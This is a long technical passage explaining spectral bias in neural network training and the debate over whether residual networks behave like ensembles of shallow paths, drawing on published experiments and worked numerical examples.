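The kernel depends only on the angle between two inputs, so rotating all the data leaves it unchanged. The modes of such a kernel are sines and cosines on a circle, and spherical harmonics, their counterparts, on a sphere. Up to a constant factor, the eigenvalues on the circle are 1/π² + 1/8 for k = 1, (k² + 1)/(π²(k² − 1)²) for even k, and 1/(π²k²) for odd k from 3 upwards. The table shows what these formulas imply.

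| Frequency k | Eigenvalue | Learning time relative to k = 1 | k² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.226 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.0563 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.00405 | 56 | 25 |
| 10 | 0.00104 | 217 | 100 |
| 20 | 0.000255 | 887 | 400 |

The extra 1/8 makes frequency 1 unusually fast to learn, so frequency 10 takes 217 times as long, rather than the 100 times the quadratic rule predicts. The rule works well between higher frequencies. For example, going from 10 to 20 multiplies the time by about four.

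Basri and colleagues tested the predictions by training networks on one wave at a time until the error fell to 5% of its initial value. They then estimated what power of k the training time grew as.

| Network | Data | Predicted power | Measured power |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, no bias, even k only | Circle | 2 | 2.15 |
| One hidden layer, with bias | Circle | 2 | 1.94 |
| Five hidden layers | Circle | 2 | 1.94 |
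| Residual, ten hidden layers | Circle | 2 | 2.11 |
| One hidden layer, no bias, even k only | Sphere | 3 | 2.74 |
| One hidden layer, with bias | Sphere | 3 | 2.87 |
| Residual, ten hidden layers | Sphere | 3 | 3.13 |

The deeper networks had only 256 units per layer and trained all their parameters, so the prediction also held for networks the proof doesn't cover. Their data lay on a circle or sphere placed at a random angle in a 30-dimensional space, and the power still matched the dimension of the data, not the space. A residual network trained as a classifier, with a cross-entropy loss instead of the squared error, gave a power of 2.34.

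*Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density* (Basri, Galun and colleagues, 2020) gives the general formula as k^d, where d is the number of input coordinates. This correctly gives k² for the circle and k³ for the ordinary sphere. The 2019 paper also gives the power as d, but it labels the sphere S^d. In that notation the circle is S^1, so the formula would give k and contradict the paper's own result of k². The rates hold for large k, so we can't simply insert d = 784 to compare the lowest frequencies of an image classifier.

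One illustration in the 2019 paper fits the theory less well. A network trained on a sum of waves with frequencies 4 and 14 fitted the slow wave after 50 passes through the data and the full function after about 22,000. The ratio between these times is about 440, while the eigenvalues predict about 15. The paper gives no common threshold for the two times, so the full fit may have had to meet a stricter standard. The tests on single waves are better evidence for the formula.

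The 2019 paper also found that a network with one hidden layer and no biases cannot represent odd frequencies above 1, so it eventually learns frequency 10 but never learns frequency 3. This is because the ReLU equals max(0, u) = u/2 + |u|/2, where u is a weighted sum of the coordinates. The u/2 term is a wave of frequency 1. The |u|/2 term has the same value at opposite points of the circle, whereas cos(3θ) has opposite signs there, so no sum of such units can produce cos(3θ). Adding biases removes this limitation, and the deep networks in the 2020 paper did not have it even without biases.

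### Uneven data

Real data are not evenly spread, and the 2020 paper extends the theory to a circle where some stretches contain more data than others. If the density p is constant within each stretch, every mode f with eigenvalue λ satisfies

f'' = −(p/πλ) f

Within a stretch where the data have density p, the solution is a wave whose frequency k satisfies k² = p/(πλ). Rearranging gives λ = p/(πk²). Learning time is proportional to 1/λ, and therefore to k²/p. Where the data are four times as dense, a network learns frequency 10 as quickly as it learns frequency 5 elsewhere.

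Basri and colleagues prove that the time to learn a wave of frequency k over the whole circle grows at most as k²/p*, up to logarithmic factors, where p* is the lowest density of the training points. In a test with densities in the ratio 1:2:4, the learning speeds were in the ratio 1:1.96:3.89. On the sphere they only conjecture the corresponding rule, k³/p*, and the evidence is weaker. When the densities of the hemispheres differed by factors of 2, 3 and 4, the learning speeds differed by factors of 1.76, 2.45 and 2.99. They attribute the shortfall to the experiment's sensitivity to where the points happen to fall.

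Uneven data density also limits the benefit of stopping training early. In one example, the target combined a slow and a fast wave, and one half of the input range had far more data than the other. The network took 40 passes to fit the slow wave in the sparse half, and by then it had fitted most of the fast wave in the dense half. If the fast wave had been noise, no stopping time would have suited both halves.

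Even this result covers only piecewise constant densities. *Tuning Frequency Bias in Neural Network Training with Nonuniform Data* (2022) notes that most practical datasets are highly clustered and that the bias still appears with them, although the theory did not extend to such data.

### Where the kernel account stops

The proofs require impractically wide networks. For deep networks, the 2020 paper assumes a width that grows at least as the 24th power of the number of training examples, so even ten examples would require roughly 10^24 units. The experiments with 256 units suggest that this requirement comes from the method of proof. But those experiments used simple networks and simple data, and Basri and colleagues left open whether the findings are relevant to large practical systems.

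A more serious limit is that the kernel account assumes a constant kernel. This holds in the lazy regime, where the parameters hardly move and the network keeps the features it had at random initialisation. Practical networks usually learn features, which changes the kernel. Its modes and eigenvalues then drift during training, so a mode that starts out slow may speed up. *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent* describes convergence with a changing kernel as largely an open question. The kernel account therefore explains early training and very wide networks well, but it is still a hypothesis for the later training of a large model.

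The exponential law also covers only the training points. At any other input, K still determines how the output changes, but the output may be wrong. Basri and colleagues fitted 51 points from cos(3θ) with a network that had no biases, adjusting only its second layer. The network matched every point exactly by using even frequencies, but it fluctuated wildly between the points. Describing behavior away from the training data requires comparing the actual network with the ideal kernel dynamics over the whole input space. Wang and Gu report that Bowman and Montúfar bounded how far finite-width networks deviate from those dynamics if both the width and the training set are large enough.

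Low frequency matters only because the modes with large eigenvalues are low-frequency waves when the data cover a circle or sphere evenly. In *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality*, Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille (2026) derive a more general relation for very deep networks. They let the width go to infinity, then the depth, and choose the spread of the initial weights so that differences between inputs neither vanish nor explode as they pass through the layers. In this limit, the kernel becomes exactly proportional to the correlation between the network's outputs for different inputs, which depends on the correlation between the inputs.

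Such a network therefore first learns the main modes of the data, meaning the patterns that account for most of the similarity between inputs. For evenly spread points on a circle, these patterns are slow waves. For clustered data, the main pattern may be the difference between two clusters, and a function that separates them can be easy to learn even if it changes abruptly between them. The result applies to fully connected networks in the lazy regime with activation functions such as tanh or sine. Its assumptions exclude ReLU, which has a kink at zero.

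### Activation functions and local features

If eigenvalues determine the order, a network whose eigenvalues are all alike should have no order. Hong, Siegel and colleagues (2022), in *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, tested this idea by replacing the ReLU. They first analyse a simplified network with n units, f(x) = Σ a_i σ(x − i/n), in which only the output weights a_i are trainable. The learning rates are then the eigenvalues of the matrix

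M_ij = ∫ σ(x − i/n) σ(x − j/n) dx

With n ReLU units, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest grows as n⁴, which is about 100 million for 100 units. The modes with large eigenvalues are smooth, and those with small ones oscillate rapidly. Each ReLU unit is active everywhere to the right of its kink, so neighbouring units have almost the same output. The network therefore needs large weights of opposite sign, whose contributions nearly cancel, to produce rapid oscillations.

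Their replacement, the Hat function, rises from 0 to 1, falls back to 0 and is zero everywhere else. With its width matched to the spacing of the units, neighbouring units overlap only slightly, and the ratio of the eigenvalues stays bounded however many units the network has. A Hat is also a sum of three ReLUs:

Hat(p) = max(0, p) − 2 max(0, p − 1) + max(0, p − 2)

A ReLU network with three times as many units can therefore compute any function that a Hat network computes. The difference in learning order comes from how the parameters represent a function, not from which functions the network can compute.

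Hong and colleagues trained networks with 8,000 hidden units on sin(x) + sin(3x) + sin(5x). With ReLU and tanh, the error fell first at low frequencies and later at high ones, but with the Hat it did not. This difference may not be due to the activation function alone, because they drew the Hat network's initial weights with a standard deviation of 0.8 and the others' with 0.1, and larger initial weights can also weaken the bias. The eigenvalue calculation does not depend on this choice, so it better supports the claim that the activation function matters.

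Making ReLU units local also reduces spectral bias. *Spectral Bias Reduction in Local Gated ReLU Architectures* (Dolean, 2026) multiplies each ReLU by a hat-shaped window, so that it acts on only a small part of the input range. In regression, the ratio between the fastest and slowest learning rates fell from 190,000 to 4.5 for models of the same size. The improvement persisted when training also adjusted the hidden layer, which the theory holds fixed.

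### Encoding the input

Fourier features change the network's input and leave the network unchanged. Suppose the input is a position x on a circle, and we give the network the pair (cos 10x, sin 10x) instead. The pair goes round the circle ten times as x goes round once. The target sin(10x) is now the second coordinate, which is a wave of frequency 1 in the new input. By the eigenvalues above, the network learns it 217 times faster than before. But the encoding is the same for x and x + 2π/10, so the network can no longer represent sin(x). A useful encoding has to include several frequencies, and the choice of frequencies determines which parts of a target the network learns early.

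In a network with sine activations, a unit that computes sin(wx + b) oscillates at frequency w, so the initial weights determine which frequencies are readily available. Dolean describes both Fourier features and sine activations as concentrating the kernel on a band of frequencies that the designer can tune. Both are standard in networks that represent images or shapes as functions of position, and in physics-informed networks, which solve differential equations.

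A sine activation is not enough to remove the bias. Hong and colleagues still observed it in shallow networks with sine activations. Their theory fixes the input weights at 1, and all shifted copies of a sine wave are combinations of just two functions, sin(x) and cos(x). Most eigenvalues of M are therefore zero, and the theory cannot explain why deeper sine networks succeed. The spread of the initial weights probably matters more than the sine activation.

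### Losses that contain derivatives

Physics-informed networks also differ from ordinary regression in their loss, which measures how badly the output violates a differential equation. Differentiating a wave of frequency k multiplies its amplitude by k, so a high-frequency error adds more to the loss than an equally large low-frequency error. Xu, Zhang and Cai cite examples in which derivatives in the loss sped up the learning of high frequencies. But high-order derivatives can make training unstable. The Deep Ritz method minimises an energy with first derivatives where a physics-informed loss would use second derivatives. It trains more stably but learns high frequencies more slowly.

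According to the review, both kinds of method generally still learn low frequencies first. The tanh calculation offers a likely reason. Derivatives multiply the gradient at frequency k by a power of k, but the network's own response falls exponentially with k, so the gradient still shrinks at high enough frequencies. The review also notes that nobody has systematically compared the different formulations.

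When the network has little spectral bias, the derivatives in the loss can make high frequencies learn first. Dolean tested the windowed ReLU model, which nearly eliminates the bias in regression, on Poisson's equation with an energy loss. The square of the first derivative in that loss contributes a factor of about k². If all frequencies would otherwise learn at similar rates, this factor makes frequency 10 learn about 100 times as fast as frequency 1. The ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest grows with the square of the number of features N, as it does without the windows, but now the low frequencies are the slow ones. Dolean corrects this by rescaling each gradient step with a matrix computed from the same eigenvalue analysis.

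### Optimizers

Rescaling the gradient in this way is called preconditioning, and several general-purpose optimizers do it without knowing the equation in advance. Ordinary gradient descent gives mode k the learning rate λ_k. *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent* derives the corresponding rates for two methods that use the curvature of the loss. With the Levenberg–Marquardt method, the rate is

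λ_k / (μ + λ_k)

where μ is an adjustable damping constant. Take three modes with eigenvalues 1, 0.01 and 0.0001. Under gradient descent, the slowest learns 10,000 times more slowly than the fastest. With μ = 0.0001, the Levenberg–Marquardt rates are roughly 1, 0.99 and 0.5, so the slowest mode takes only twice as long.

The Gauss–Newton method goes further and gives the rate 1 to every mode whose eigenvalue exceeds a cut-off. Modes below the cut-off have rate zero, because dividing by tiny eigenvalues would amplify rounding errors. With a cut-off of 0.001, the third mode in the example would never improve. The excluded modes typically have the highest frequencies, so the network may never learn part of the target. In the paper's experiments, Gauss–Newton reduced the error at the same exponential rate across frequencies.

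Xu, Zhang and Cai report that researchers have found spectral bias even with some methods that use curvature, including L-BFGS and other quasi-Newton methods, which estimate the curvature from previous steps. Adam, the usual choice for large networks, speeds up training, but it ignores interactions between parameters, and modes with small eigenvalues typically depend on many parameters at once. This agrees with the sine-fitting experiments, where networks trained with Adam still learned low frequencies first.

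Removing the bias can also reduce accuracy on new data. *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent* examines grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but performs well on test data only much later. A network for classifying handwritten digits showed this delay when its initial weights were multiplied by 8. Levenberg–Marquardt shortened the delay but ended with lower test accuracy than first-order methods such as Adam. Switching to a first-order method partway through restored the accuracy. The low-frequency preference may therefore help networks generalise, but the paper instead proposes that curvature-based methods keep the network too close to the lazy regime to learn useful features. The digit experiment does not show which explanation is correct.

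### Kolmogorov–Arnold networks and correlated inputs

Kolmogorov–Arnold networks learn their activation curves, which are built from splines, smooth bumps that each cover only a short interval. The splines provide the same benefit as the Hat function. Zeng, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Autocorrelation Reintroduces Spectral Bias in KANs for Time Series Forecasting*, recall an earlier result for a single layer of this type. Excluding directions that do not affect the output, the ratio of the layer's largest eigenvalue to its smallest is at most a constant times the number of inputs. Adding more splines for finer detail does not raise this limit, whereas the ratio for ReLU networks grows as n⁴ with the width n. This helps explain why shallow Kolmogorov–Arnold networks have learned high frequencies quickly in experiments.

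The result assumes that the inputs are statistically independent. This is false in forecasting, where the inputs are successive values of one time series. Today's temperature, for example, is usually close to yesterday's. Two inputs with correlation r have a correlation matrix with eigenvalues 1 + r and 1 − r, whose ratio is 19 for r = 0.9 and 199 for r = 0.99. Zeng and colleagues derive limits on the network's eigenvalue ratio that grow with the correlation matrix's eigenvalue ratio. The derivation is approximate, since correlation alone does not determine how the spline outputs vary together.

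Their experiments on artificial time series are consistent with this. As the correlation between successive values increased, the networks gradually lost their ability to learn high frequencies. Zeng and colleagues then applied a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the window of past values as a list of wave amplitudes that are much less correlated. When given these amplitudes as inputs, the same kind of network had a much weaker bias toward low frequencies. Correlations in the data had therefore restored much of the bias that the splines had removed.

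## Residual networks as collections of short paths

Veit and colleagues argue that a residual network with 54 blocks, though computed as one long chain, behaves like many much shallower networks that share weights. Their argument starts from an algebraic expansion that splits into separate paths only if the blocks are linear. Real blocks are nonlinear, which limits what their experiments can show.

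### Expanding three blocks

Take a network with three residual blocks and input y_0. The first block adds a = f_1(y_0) to the running sum, and the second adds b = f_2(y_0 + a). The third block receives y_0 + a + b, so the output is

y_3 = y_0 + a + b + f_3(y_0 + a + b)

If we replace a and b by their definitions, y_0 appears eight times, once for each path from input to output. At each block, a path either goes through the block's layers or takes the skip connection around them. Veit and colleagues label paths with zeros and ones, so 101 goes through blocks 1 and 3 and skips block 2. Three blocks give eight paths, and n blocks give 2^n.

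The length of a path is the number of blocks it goes through. A network with n blocks has C(n, k) paths of length k, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k blocks out of n. Most paths are therefore about half as long as the longest one. In a network with 54 blocks, more than 95% of paths go through 19 to 35 blocks. A plain network such as VGG has no skip connections, so it has only one path through its layers.

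A simple case shows how much the paths of each length can matter. Let every block compute f_i(x) = 0.1x, so that each block turns x into 1.1x. A network of 54 such blocks multiplies its input by 1.1^54, or about 172, and the binomial theorem splits this number by path length:

1.1^54 = Σ C(54, k) · 0.1^k

| Path length k | Number of paths | Contribution of each | Total contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
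| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1,431 | 10^−2 | 14.3 |
| 5 | 3.2 million | 10^−5 | 31.6 |
| 10 | 24 billion | 10^−10 | 2.4 |
| 27 | 1.9 × 10^15 | 10^−27 | 2 × 10^−12 |

In a residual network of 54 blocks with f_i(x) = 0.1x, the mean path length is 27 blocks if every path counts equally. Weighted by contribution, it is 54 × 0.1/1.1, or about 4.9, and paths of length 2 to 8 supply 91% of the output. There are far more long paths, but each contributes too little for their number to compensate. The weighted mean depends on how strong the blocks are, and would be 18 with f_i(x) = 0.5x.

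### Why nonlinear blocks do not separate

In the linear example, each path is a function that we could compute on its own and add to the others. For real blocks, we would have to split what the second block adds, f_2(y_0 + f_1(y_0)), into a path through block 2 alone and a path through both blocks:

f_2(y_0 + f_1(y_0)) = f_2(y_0) + f_2(f_1(y_0))

This holds for every input only if f_2 is linear. Even a constant bias breaks it, because the right-hand side counts the bias twice.

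Suppose a network has two blocks that both square their input, and let y_0 = 1. The first block gives 1 + 1 = 2, and the second gives 2 + 4 = 6. If we compute the four paths separately, each gives 1, and they add up to 4. The missing 2 comes from the expansion of the second block's square:

(y_0 + y_0²)² = y_0² + 2y_0³ + y_0⁴

The first term is the path through block 2 alone and the last is the path through both blocks. The middle term is an interaction between the two blocks that belongs to neither path. It arises because block 1 changes block 2's input. Real blocks contain ReLUs and normalisation, which also produce interactions. The 2^n paths therefore correctly describe how the blocks are connected, but they are not 2^n functions that add up to the output.

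### The argument for an ensemble

An ensemble combines the outputs of several models so that their separate errors partly cancel. Veit and colleagues argue that a residual network behaves like an ensemble of relatively shallow networks because it contains many paths, the paths depend only weakly on each other, accuracy falls smoothly as paths are removed, and short paths carry almost all of the training gradient. They acknowledge that it is not strictly an ensemble.

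The paths in a residual network are less varied than their number suggests. A network with 54 blocks has about 18 quadrillion paths, and every block lies on half of them. The members of an ordinary ensemble have their own weights and usually train separately, so their errors are partly independent. In a residual network, one badly trained block affects half of the paths, and training adjusts all the paths together to reduce a single loss. Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, call the ensemble analogy "not exact" because the paths share parameters. The number of paths alone is therefore no reason to expect their errors to cancel.

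### Deleting and reordering blocks

To test whether paths depend on each other, Veit and colleagues deleted parts of two networks already trained on CIFAR-10: a 110-layer residual network with 54 blocks and a 15-layer VGG network. To delete a residual block, they removed its layers and kept the skip connection, so that y_i = y_(i-1). Deleting any one VGG layer reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. Deleting one residual block usually made no noticeable difference, but the error rose modestly when the block was one of the few that downsample (reduce the image's resolution). A 200-layer residual network trained on ImageNet gave similar results.

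One VGG layer is a larger share of its network than one of the residual network's 54 blocks, but this can hardly explain such a big gap. The result shows that removing a single block usually does little harm to a trained residual network, but not whether the network tolerates losing many blocks at once.

When Veit and colleagues deleted several blocks at random, the error rose smoothly. With 10 blocks deleted, it was about 20%, more than triple the 6.10% error of the intact network in their retraining experiment, although they describe the performance loss up to that point as slight. With 20 deleted, performance dropped severely.

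They explain this tolerance by noting that deletion mostly removes long paths. If d of n blocks are gone, the share of paths of length x that survives is

C(n − d, x) / C(n, x)

For 54 blocks, this gives:

| Blocks deleted | Length 5 | Length 11 | Length 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 80% | 69% |
| 10 | 34% | 8% | 1.5% |
| 20 | 9% | 0.3% | 0.005% |

According to the measurements in "Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks", paths of length 5 to 17 carry the gradient. Deleting 10 blocks removes a larger share of the long paths, but it also removes most paths in this range, including 92% of those of length 11. An ensemble that averages its members could lose that many and still work if the remaining members were good. A residual network adds its terms, so losing them also changes the size of the output. In the linear example, deleting 10 blocks cuts the output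 from 172 to 66.

In another experiment, they swapped random pairs of blocks with matching dimensions, leaving out the downsampling blocks. Error again rose smoothly as the order moved further from the original. Reordering puts blocks in sequences that never occurred during training, so if each block relied on the exact output of its predecessor, we would expect accuracy to collapse suddenly. But a smooth decline in accuracy is weak evidence that the network acts as an ensemble, because any process made of many small, somewhat redundant steps would probably decline smoothly too.

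### Measuring the interactions between blocks

Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do ResNets Route?*, tested dependence more directly by switching blocks on and off in every possible combination. They ran all 256 combinations of ResNet-18's 8 blocks on 10,000 ImageNet images, and all 65,536 combinations of ResNet-34's 16 blocks on 1,000 images.

If the network averaged its subnetworks, the mean of the 256 outputs should roughly reproduce the full network's prediction. The mean matched the full network's predicted class for only 0.6% of the images. This rules out a literal average over all subnetworks, but the test is harsh because most of the 256 subnetworks lack at least three of the eight blocks. Removing a similar share, 20 of 54 blocks, severely damaged the network of Veit and colleagues.

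Yan and colleagues then calculated how much each group of blocks jointly contributes to the output. For two blocks, this is the output with both, minus the output with only the first, minus the output with only the second, plus the output with neither. In the squaring example, it is 6 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 3, which is the sum of the path through both blocks (1) and the interaction (2). Linear blocks do not interact, so the calculation gives exactly the path's contribution. It therefore naturally extends the path expansion to nonlinear networks, and the terms for all groups add up to the full output.

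The squared size of these terms peaked at groups of five blocks in ResNet-18 and ten blocks in ResNet-34. Yan and colleagues conclude that the existence of short paths doesn't mean blocks act alone or in small groups.

Part of this peak may come from the calculation. The term for a group of k blocks adds and subtracts 2^k outputs, so irregular variation accumulates as k grows. If the outputs of the cut networks were unrelated random numbers of equal spread, the mean group size would be 5.3 for 8 blocks and 10.7 for 16. The measured means were about 5.0 and 9.9, so the outputs seem to vary quite irregularly as more blocks are removed. This contradicts the idea that paths depend only weakly on one another when many blocks are missing. The measurements are weaker evidence that the intact network works in groups of five or ten blocks.

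### Which paths carry the gradient

The output of a nonlinear network doesn't split into separate paths, but its gradient does. By the chain rule, the slope of the output with respect to the input is a product with one factor, 1 + f_i', for each block. Multiplying out the product gives exactly one term per path. In the squaring example, the slopes of the blocks are 2 and 4, and (1 + 2)(1 + 4) = 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15. (For blocks with many inputs, the slopes are matrices, and the same expansion holds.)

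Veit and colleagues measured these terms in a trained network with 54 blocks. They fed a batch of images forward through the whole network. In the backward pass, they sent the gradient through the layers of k randomly chosen blocks and the skip connections of all the others, then recorded its size at the network's input. They took 1,000 measurements for each path length k. The gradient shrank roughly exponentially with path length. They multiplied the average gradient size at each length by the number of paths of that length and found that almost all of the gradient came from paths through 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of all paths. Each block has two layers, so these paths are 10 to 34 layers deep.

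This closely resembles the linear example with 0.27 in place of 0.1. The weighted mean path length would then be 11.5 blocks, with more than 95% of the weight on paths between 5 and 17 blocks long.

Multiplying gradient size by the number of paths gives an upper limit on what each path length contributes, because gradients that point in different directions partly cancel. The range of 5 to 17 also comes from a network that had already finished training. De and Smith (2020), in *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks*, show that before training, batch normalisation shrinks each block's output relative to the skip connection by a factor on the order of the square root of the depth. The blocks therefore start close to passing their input through unchanged, which favours short paths early in training. *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* (2016)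 describes residual networks as a dynamic ensemble whose effective capacity changes during training, typically through the scale factor in batch normalisation.

The gradient along a short path can also depend on a deep computation. In the squaring example, the gradient path through block 2 alone contributes 4, but it would contribute only 2 if block 1 were absent. The path skips block 1, but the slope of block 2 depends on its input, which block 1 changed. Similarly, a gradient path in the 54-block network can skip 43 blocks, while every slope along the path depends on the blocks before it. Training can therefore build a deep computation using gradients from short paths, so any conclusion about which functions short paths make likely needs a further argument.

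### Training on short paths only

Veit and colleagues also retrained the network using only short paths. For each batch, they picked 23 of the 54 blocks and skipped the rest, which centred the path lengths on 11.5. This gave an error of 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for ordinary training, a difference that was not statistically significant. They conclude that training does not need long paths.

This is their strongest evidence, because it intervenes in training instead of just measuring it. But 23 blocks applied in sequence are still 46 layers deep, so the experiment shows that paths longer than 23 blocks are unnecessary, not that 5 to 17 blocks would be enough. Skipping random blocks can also reduce error by itself. Stochastic depth, which does this deliberately, gives a 110-layer network an error of 5.25%, compared with about 6.4% for ordinary training, according to a table compiled in *Multi-Residual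 Networks* (Abdi and Nahavandi, 2016). Removing long paths could therefore have done some harm that this benefit concealed. A fairer comparison would match the amount of random skipping and vary only the length of the paths.

### Replacing depth with parallel functions

Abdi and Nahavandi tested the ensemble view by building shallow networks with many paths. Each block of their multi-residual network adds up k separate functions of the same input:

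x_(l+1) = x_l + f¹(x_l) + f²(x_l) + … + f^k(x_l)

A network with 14 layers and ten functions per block had an error of 6.42% on CIFAR-10. Published results for 110-layer residual networks with about the same number of parameters were 6.37% and 6.61%. They also trained three pairs of networks matched for parameters, with four functions per block in the shallower network of each pair:

| Parameters | Residual network | Error | Multi-residual network | Error |
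|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.29 million | 24 layers | 7.75% | 8 layers | 9.28% |
| 1.0 million | 68 layers | 6.27% | 20 layers | 6.31% |
| 1.7 million | 110 layers | 6.02% | 30 layers | 5.89% |

On ImageNet, a 101-layer network with two functions per block had an error of 21.53%, slightly lower than a 200-layer residual network's 21.66%. An 18-layer version had an error of 27.39%, higher than a 34-layer residual network's 26.73%. Abdi and Nahavandi infer that depth matters up to a threshold, about 20 layers in their CIFAR-10 experiments, and that beyond it adding parallel functions is at least as useful as adding layers. The 14-layer result is less impressive when compared with their own 110-layer run, which had an error of 6.02%.

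They credit the result to the number of paths, which they put at 2^(kn) for n blocks of k functions each. This counts two functions in the same block as forming a path together, although neither feeds into the other. In the expansion by Veit and colleagues, a path either skips a block or goes through one of its k functions, which gives (k + 1)^n paths. The 14-layer network then has 11^6 paths, about 1.8 million, while the 110-layer network has 18 quadrillion. The 14-layer network comes within half a percentage point of the 110-layer network with ten billion times fewer paths, so the number of paths can't matter very much.

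The experiment supports the other half of the ensemble view, that a task like CIFAR-10 doesn't require long chains. But it only compares the accuracy of two designs, and equally accurate networks can work quite differently. The success of shallow networks therefore doesn't show that the deep one operates as a set of shallow ones.

### The expansion of 2025

Dherin and Munn set out to put the ensemble view on a mathematical footing. They multiply each block's output by a number λ, so that a block computes z + λF_i(z), and expand the whole stack in powers of λ:

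R(z) = z + λ Σ F_i(z) + λ² Σ F_j'(z) F_i(z) + …

The second sum runs over all pairs in which block i comes before block j. The term of order λ sums the effects of each block acting alone on the original input, and the term of order λ² sums the effects of pairs. Dherin and Munn describe these terms as ensembles of increasingly complex models, so adding depth adds members to the ensembles.

The members of this ensemble are different from the paths of Veit and colleagues. A path through blocks i and j would compute F_j(F_i(z)), whereas the expansion contains F_j'(z)F_i(z), which is the slope of block j at the original input multiplied by the output of block i. For two squaring blocks, the expansion is

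R(z) = z + 2λz² + 2λ²z³ + λ³z⁴

The term at order λ² is 2z³, the interaction that belonged to no path. The path through both blocks, z⁴, appears only at order λ³. The theorem therefore gives "ensemble" a precise meaning but does not prove that a network is a sum of its paths.

The expansion is a Taylor series, so its first few terms approximate the network well only if the blocks are smooth and λ is small, but ordinary networks use λ = 1. Yan and colleagues reduced λ in trained networks without retraining them. In ResNet-18, λ = 0.1 lowered the mean size of the interacting groups from 5.0 to 1.1, as the expansion would suggest. But the predictions had already changed at larger values of λ, matching the originals on 73% of images at λ = 0.8 and only 5% at λ = 0.5. A trained ResNet-18 therefore needs the higher-order terms, though a network trained from the start with a small λ might need them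 less.

The theorem is more useful for explaining why deep networks need normalisation. The number of order-k terms grows roughly as n^k/k!, so with λ = 1 the output can grow very large as depth increases. Dherin and Munn propose λ = 1/n, which turns the sums into something like averages. On CIFAR-10 with n = 1,000 and no normalisation, training failed at λ = 1. Accuracy was 81.5% at λ = 1/n and 86.8% at λ = 1/√n, the latter close to the 88.3% of a network with batch normalisation.

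Dherin and Munn suspect that 1/n suppresses the higher-order terms too much. In the linear example with n = 1,000, a block strength of 1/n would give a weighted mean path length of about 1, and 1/√n would give about 31. These figures are too high for real blocks, which don't all push in the same direction. The comparison still suggests that accuracy improves when a network combines several blocks in sequence, which very short paths alone could not do.

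### Blocks as successive refinements

The deletion experiments do not explain why a block still works when its input changes. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, raise this question against the ensemble view, since every shallow subnetwork would face the same problem. They propose that all blocks within a stage (a run of blocks with the same dimensions) estimate the same features, with the first block producing a rough estimate and the later ones refining it. New kinds of features appear only between stages, where the dimensions change.

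On this reading, deleting a block gives the next one a slightly worse estimate of the same features, which it can process much as before. Swapping two blocks within a stage does little harm because they have the same kind of input and output. Both readings therefore predict the main results of Veit and colleagues.

Greff and colleagues tested their idea on a 50-layer network with 5,000 ImageNet images. If blocks refine an estimate, a feature's value after each block should on average equal its final value, and the spread of the errors should shrink from block to block. This held in three of the four stages. In the last stage, the early estimates were too low on average. But the spread of errors measured against a stage's own final output would tend to shrink even without refinement, because fewer additions remain after each block. In *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, Gahtan, Galil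 and Bronstein (2026) make the related point that a language model's states at different depths resemble each other partly because they are running sums, so the resemblance is not evidence that layers go unused.

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, give refinement a more exact meaning. If a block's output F(h) is small, the loss after the block is approximately

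L(h + F(h)) ≈ L(h) + F(h) · ∂L/∂h

The loss falls if F(h) points against the gradient ∂L/∂h, so training should encourage each block to take a small downhill step in the space of activations. In four architectures trained on CIFAR-10, the blocks' outputs did point against the gradient on average, most clearly in the later blocks. The alignment was weak in the last block of a 110-layer network, where the cosine of the angle between the output and the gradient was about −0.1. This result also fits both readings, since a useful new member of an ensemble lowers the loss too.

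The two readings differ on which blocks should matter. Deleting a block removes half of all paths, and the number lost at each length is the same whichever block is deleted, so path counts predict equal damage from every deletion. Veit and colleagues found more damage at the downsampling blocks. Jastrzębski and colleagues found that in two architectures with few other layers to change the representation, deleting the first block was catastrophic, while deleting most later blocks had little effect. In those networks, the first block changed its input by up to twice the input's size. They conclude that early blocks tend to build new features and later ones tend to refine them. The ensemble view could explain these results if some paths matter more than others, but then the number of surviving paths no longer predicts the damage.

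Repeating a block should also distinguish the readings. In an ensemble, this would only give some members more weight, whereas a refining block should improve the estimate further. Jastrzębski and colleagues applied the last block of a 110-layer network 20 extra times. They had to scale down the block's output to keep the activations from exploding. With scaling, accuracy on borderline test images rose from 43% to 53%, but there were only 51 such images on average, so this is a gain of about five images. The test loss also increased.

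If later blocks all performed the same refinement, they could share one set of weights. Sharing the weights without other changes made the network overfit. With separate normalisation for each step, a 110-layer network with shared blocks had an error of 6.62%. An ordinary 38-layer network with as many parameters had an error of 6.99%, and a 110-layer network without sharing had an error of 6.13%. The later blocks therefore seem to perform similar but not identical refinements.

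A more decisive experiment would delete an early block and record how the outputs of the later blocks change. These outputs should stay about the same if the paths are nearly independent, but should partly make up for the missing correction if the blocks refine a shared estimate. Yan and colleagues' interaction measurements show that a block's contribution depends on which others are present, but we cannot tell from the size of the interactions alone whether the later blocks compensate for the deleted one or merely malfunction.

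## Whether language models average over similar layers

Veit and colleagues proposed the ensemble view for the image classifiers of 2016. Today's language models are also residual networks, but they predict text, use attention and often generate long reasoning before answering. In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) argue that the ensemble view also fits these models. They report that loss falls in inverse proportion to depth, "probably" because functionally similar layers average out each other's errors.

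### Three ways of using depth

Liu and colleagues distinguish three ways a network can use its layers. In compositional assembly, each layer builds something more abstract from the results of earlier layers, so early layers might handle syntax and later ones reasoning. In procedural assembly, each layer moves the representation a short distance along a smooth path from input to output. In ensemble averaging, every layer approximates the whole transformation and adds a small share of it, and the layers' errors partly cancel.

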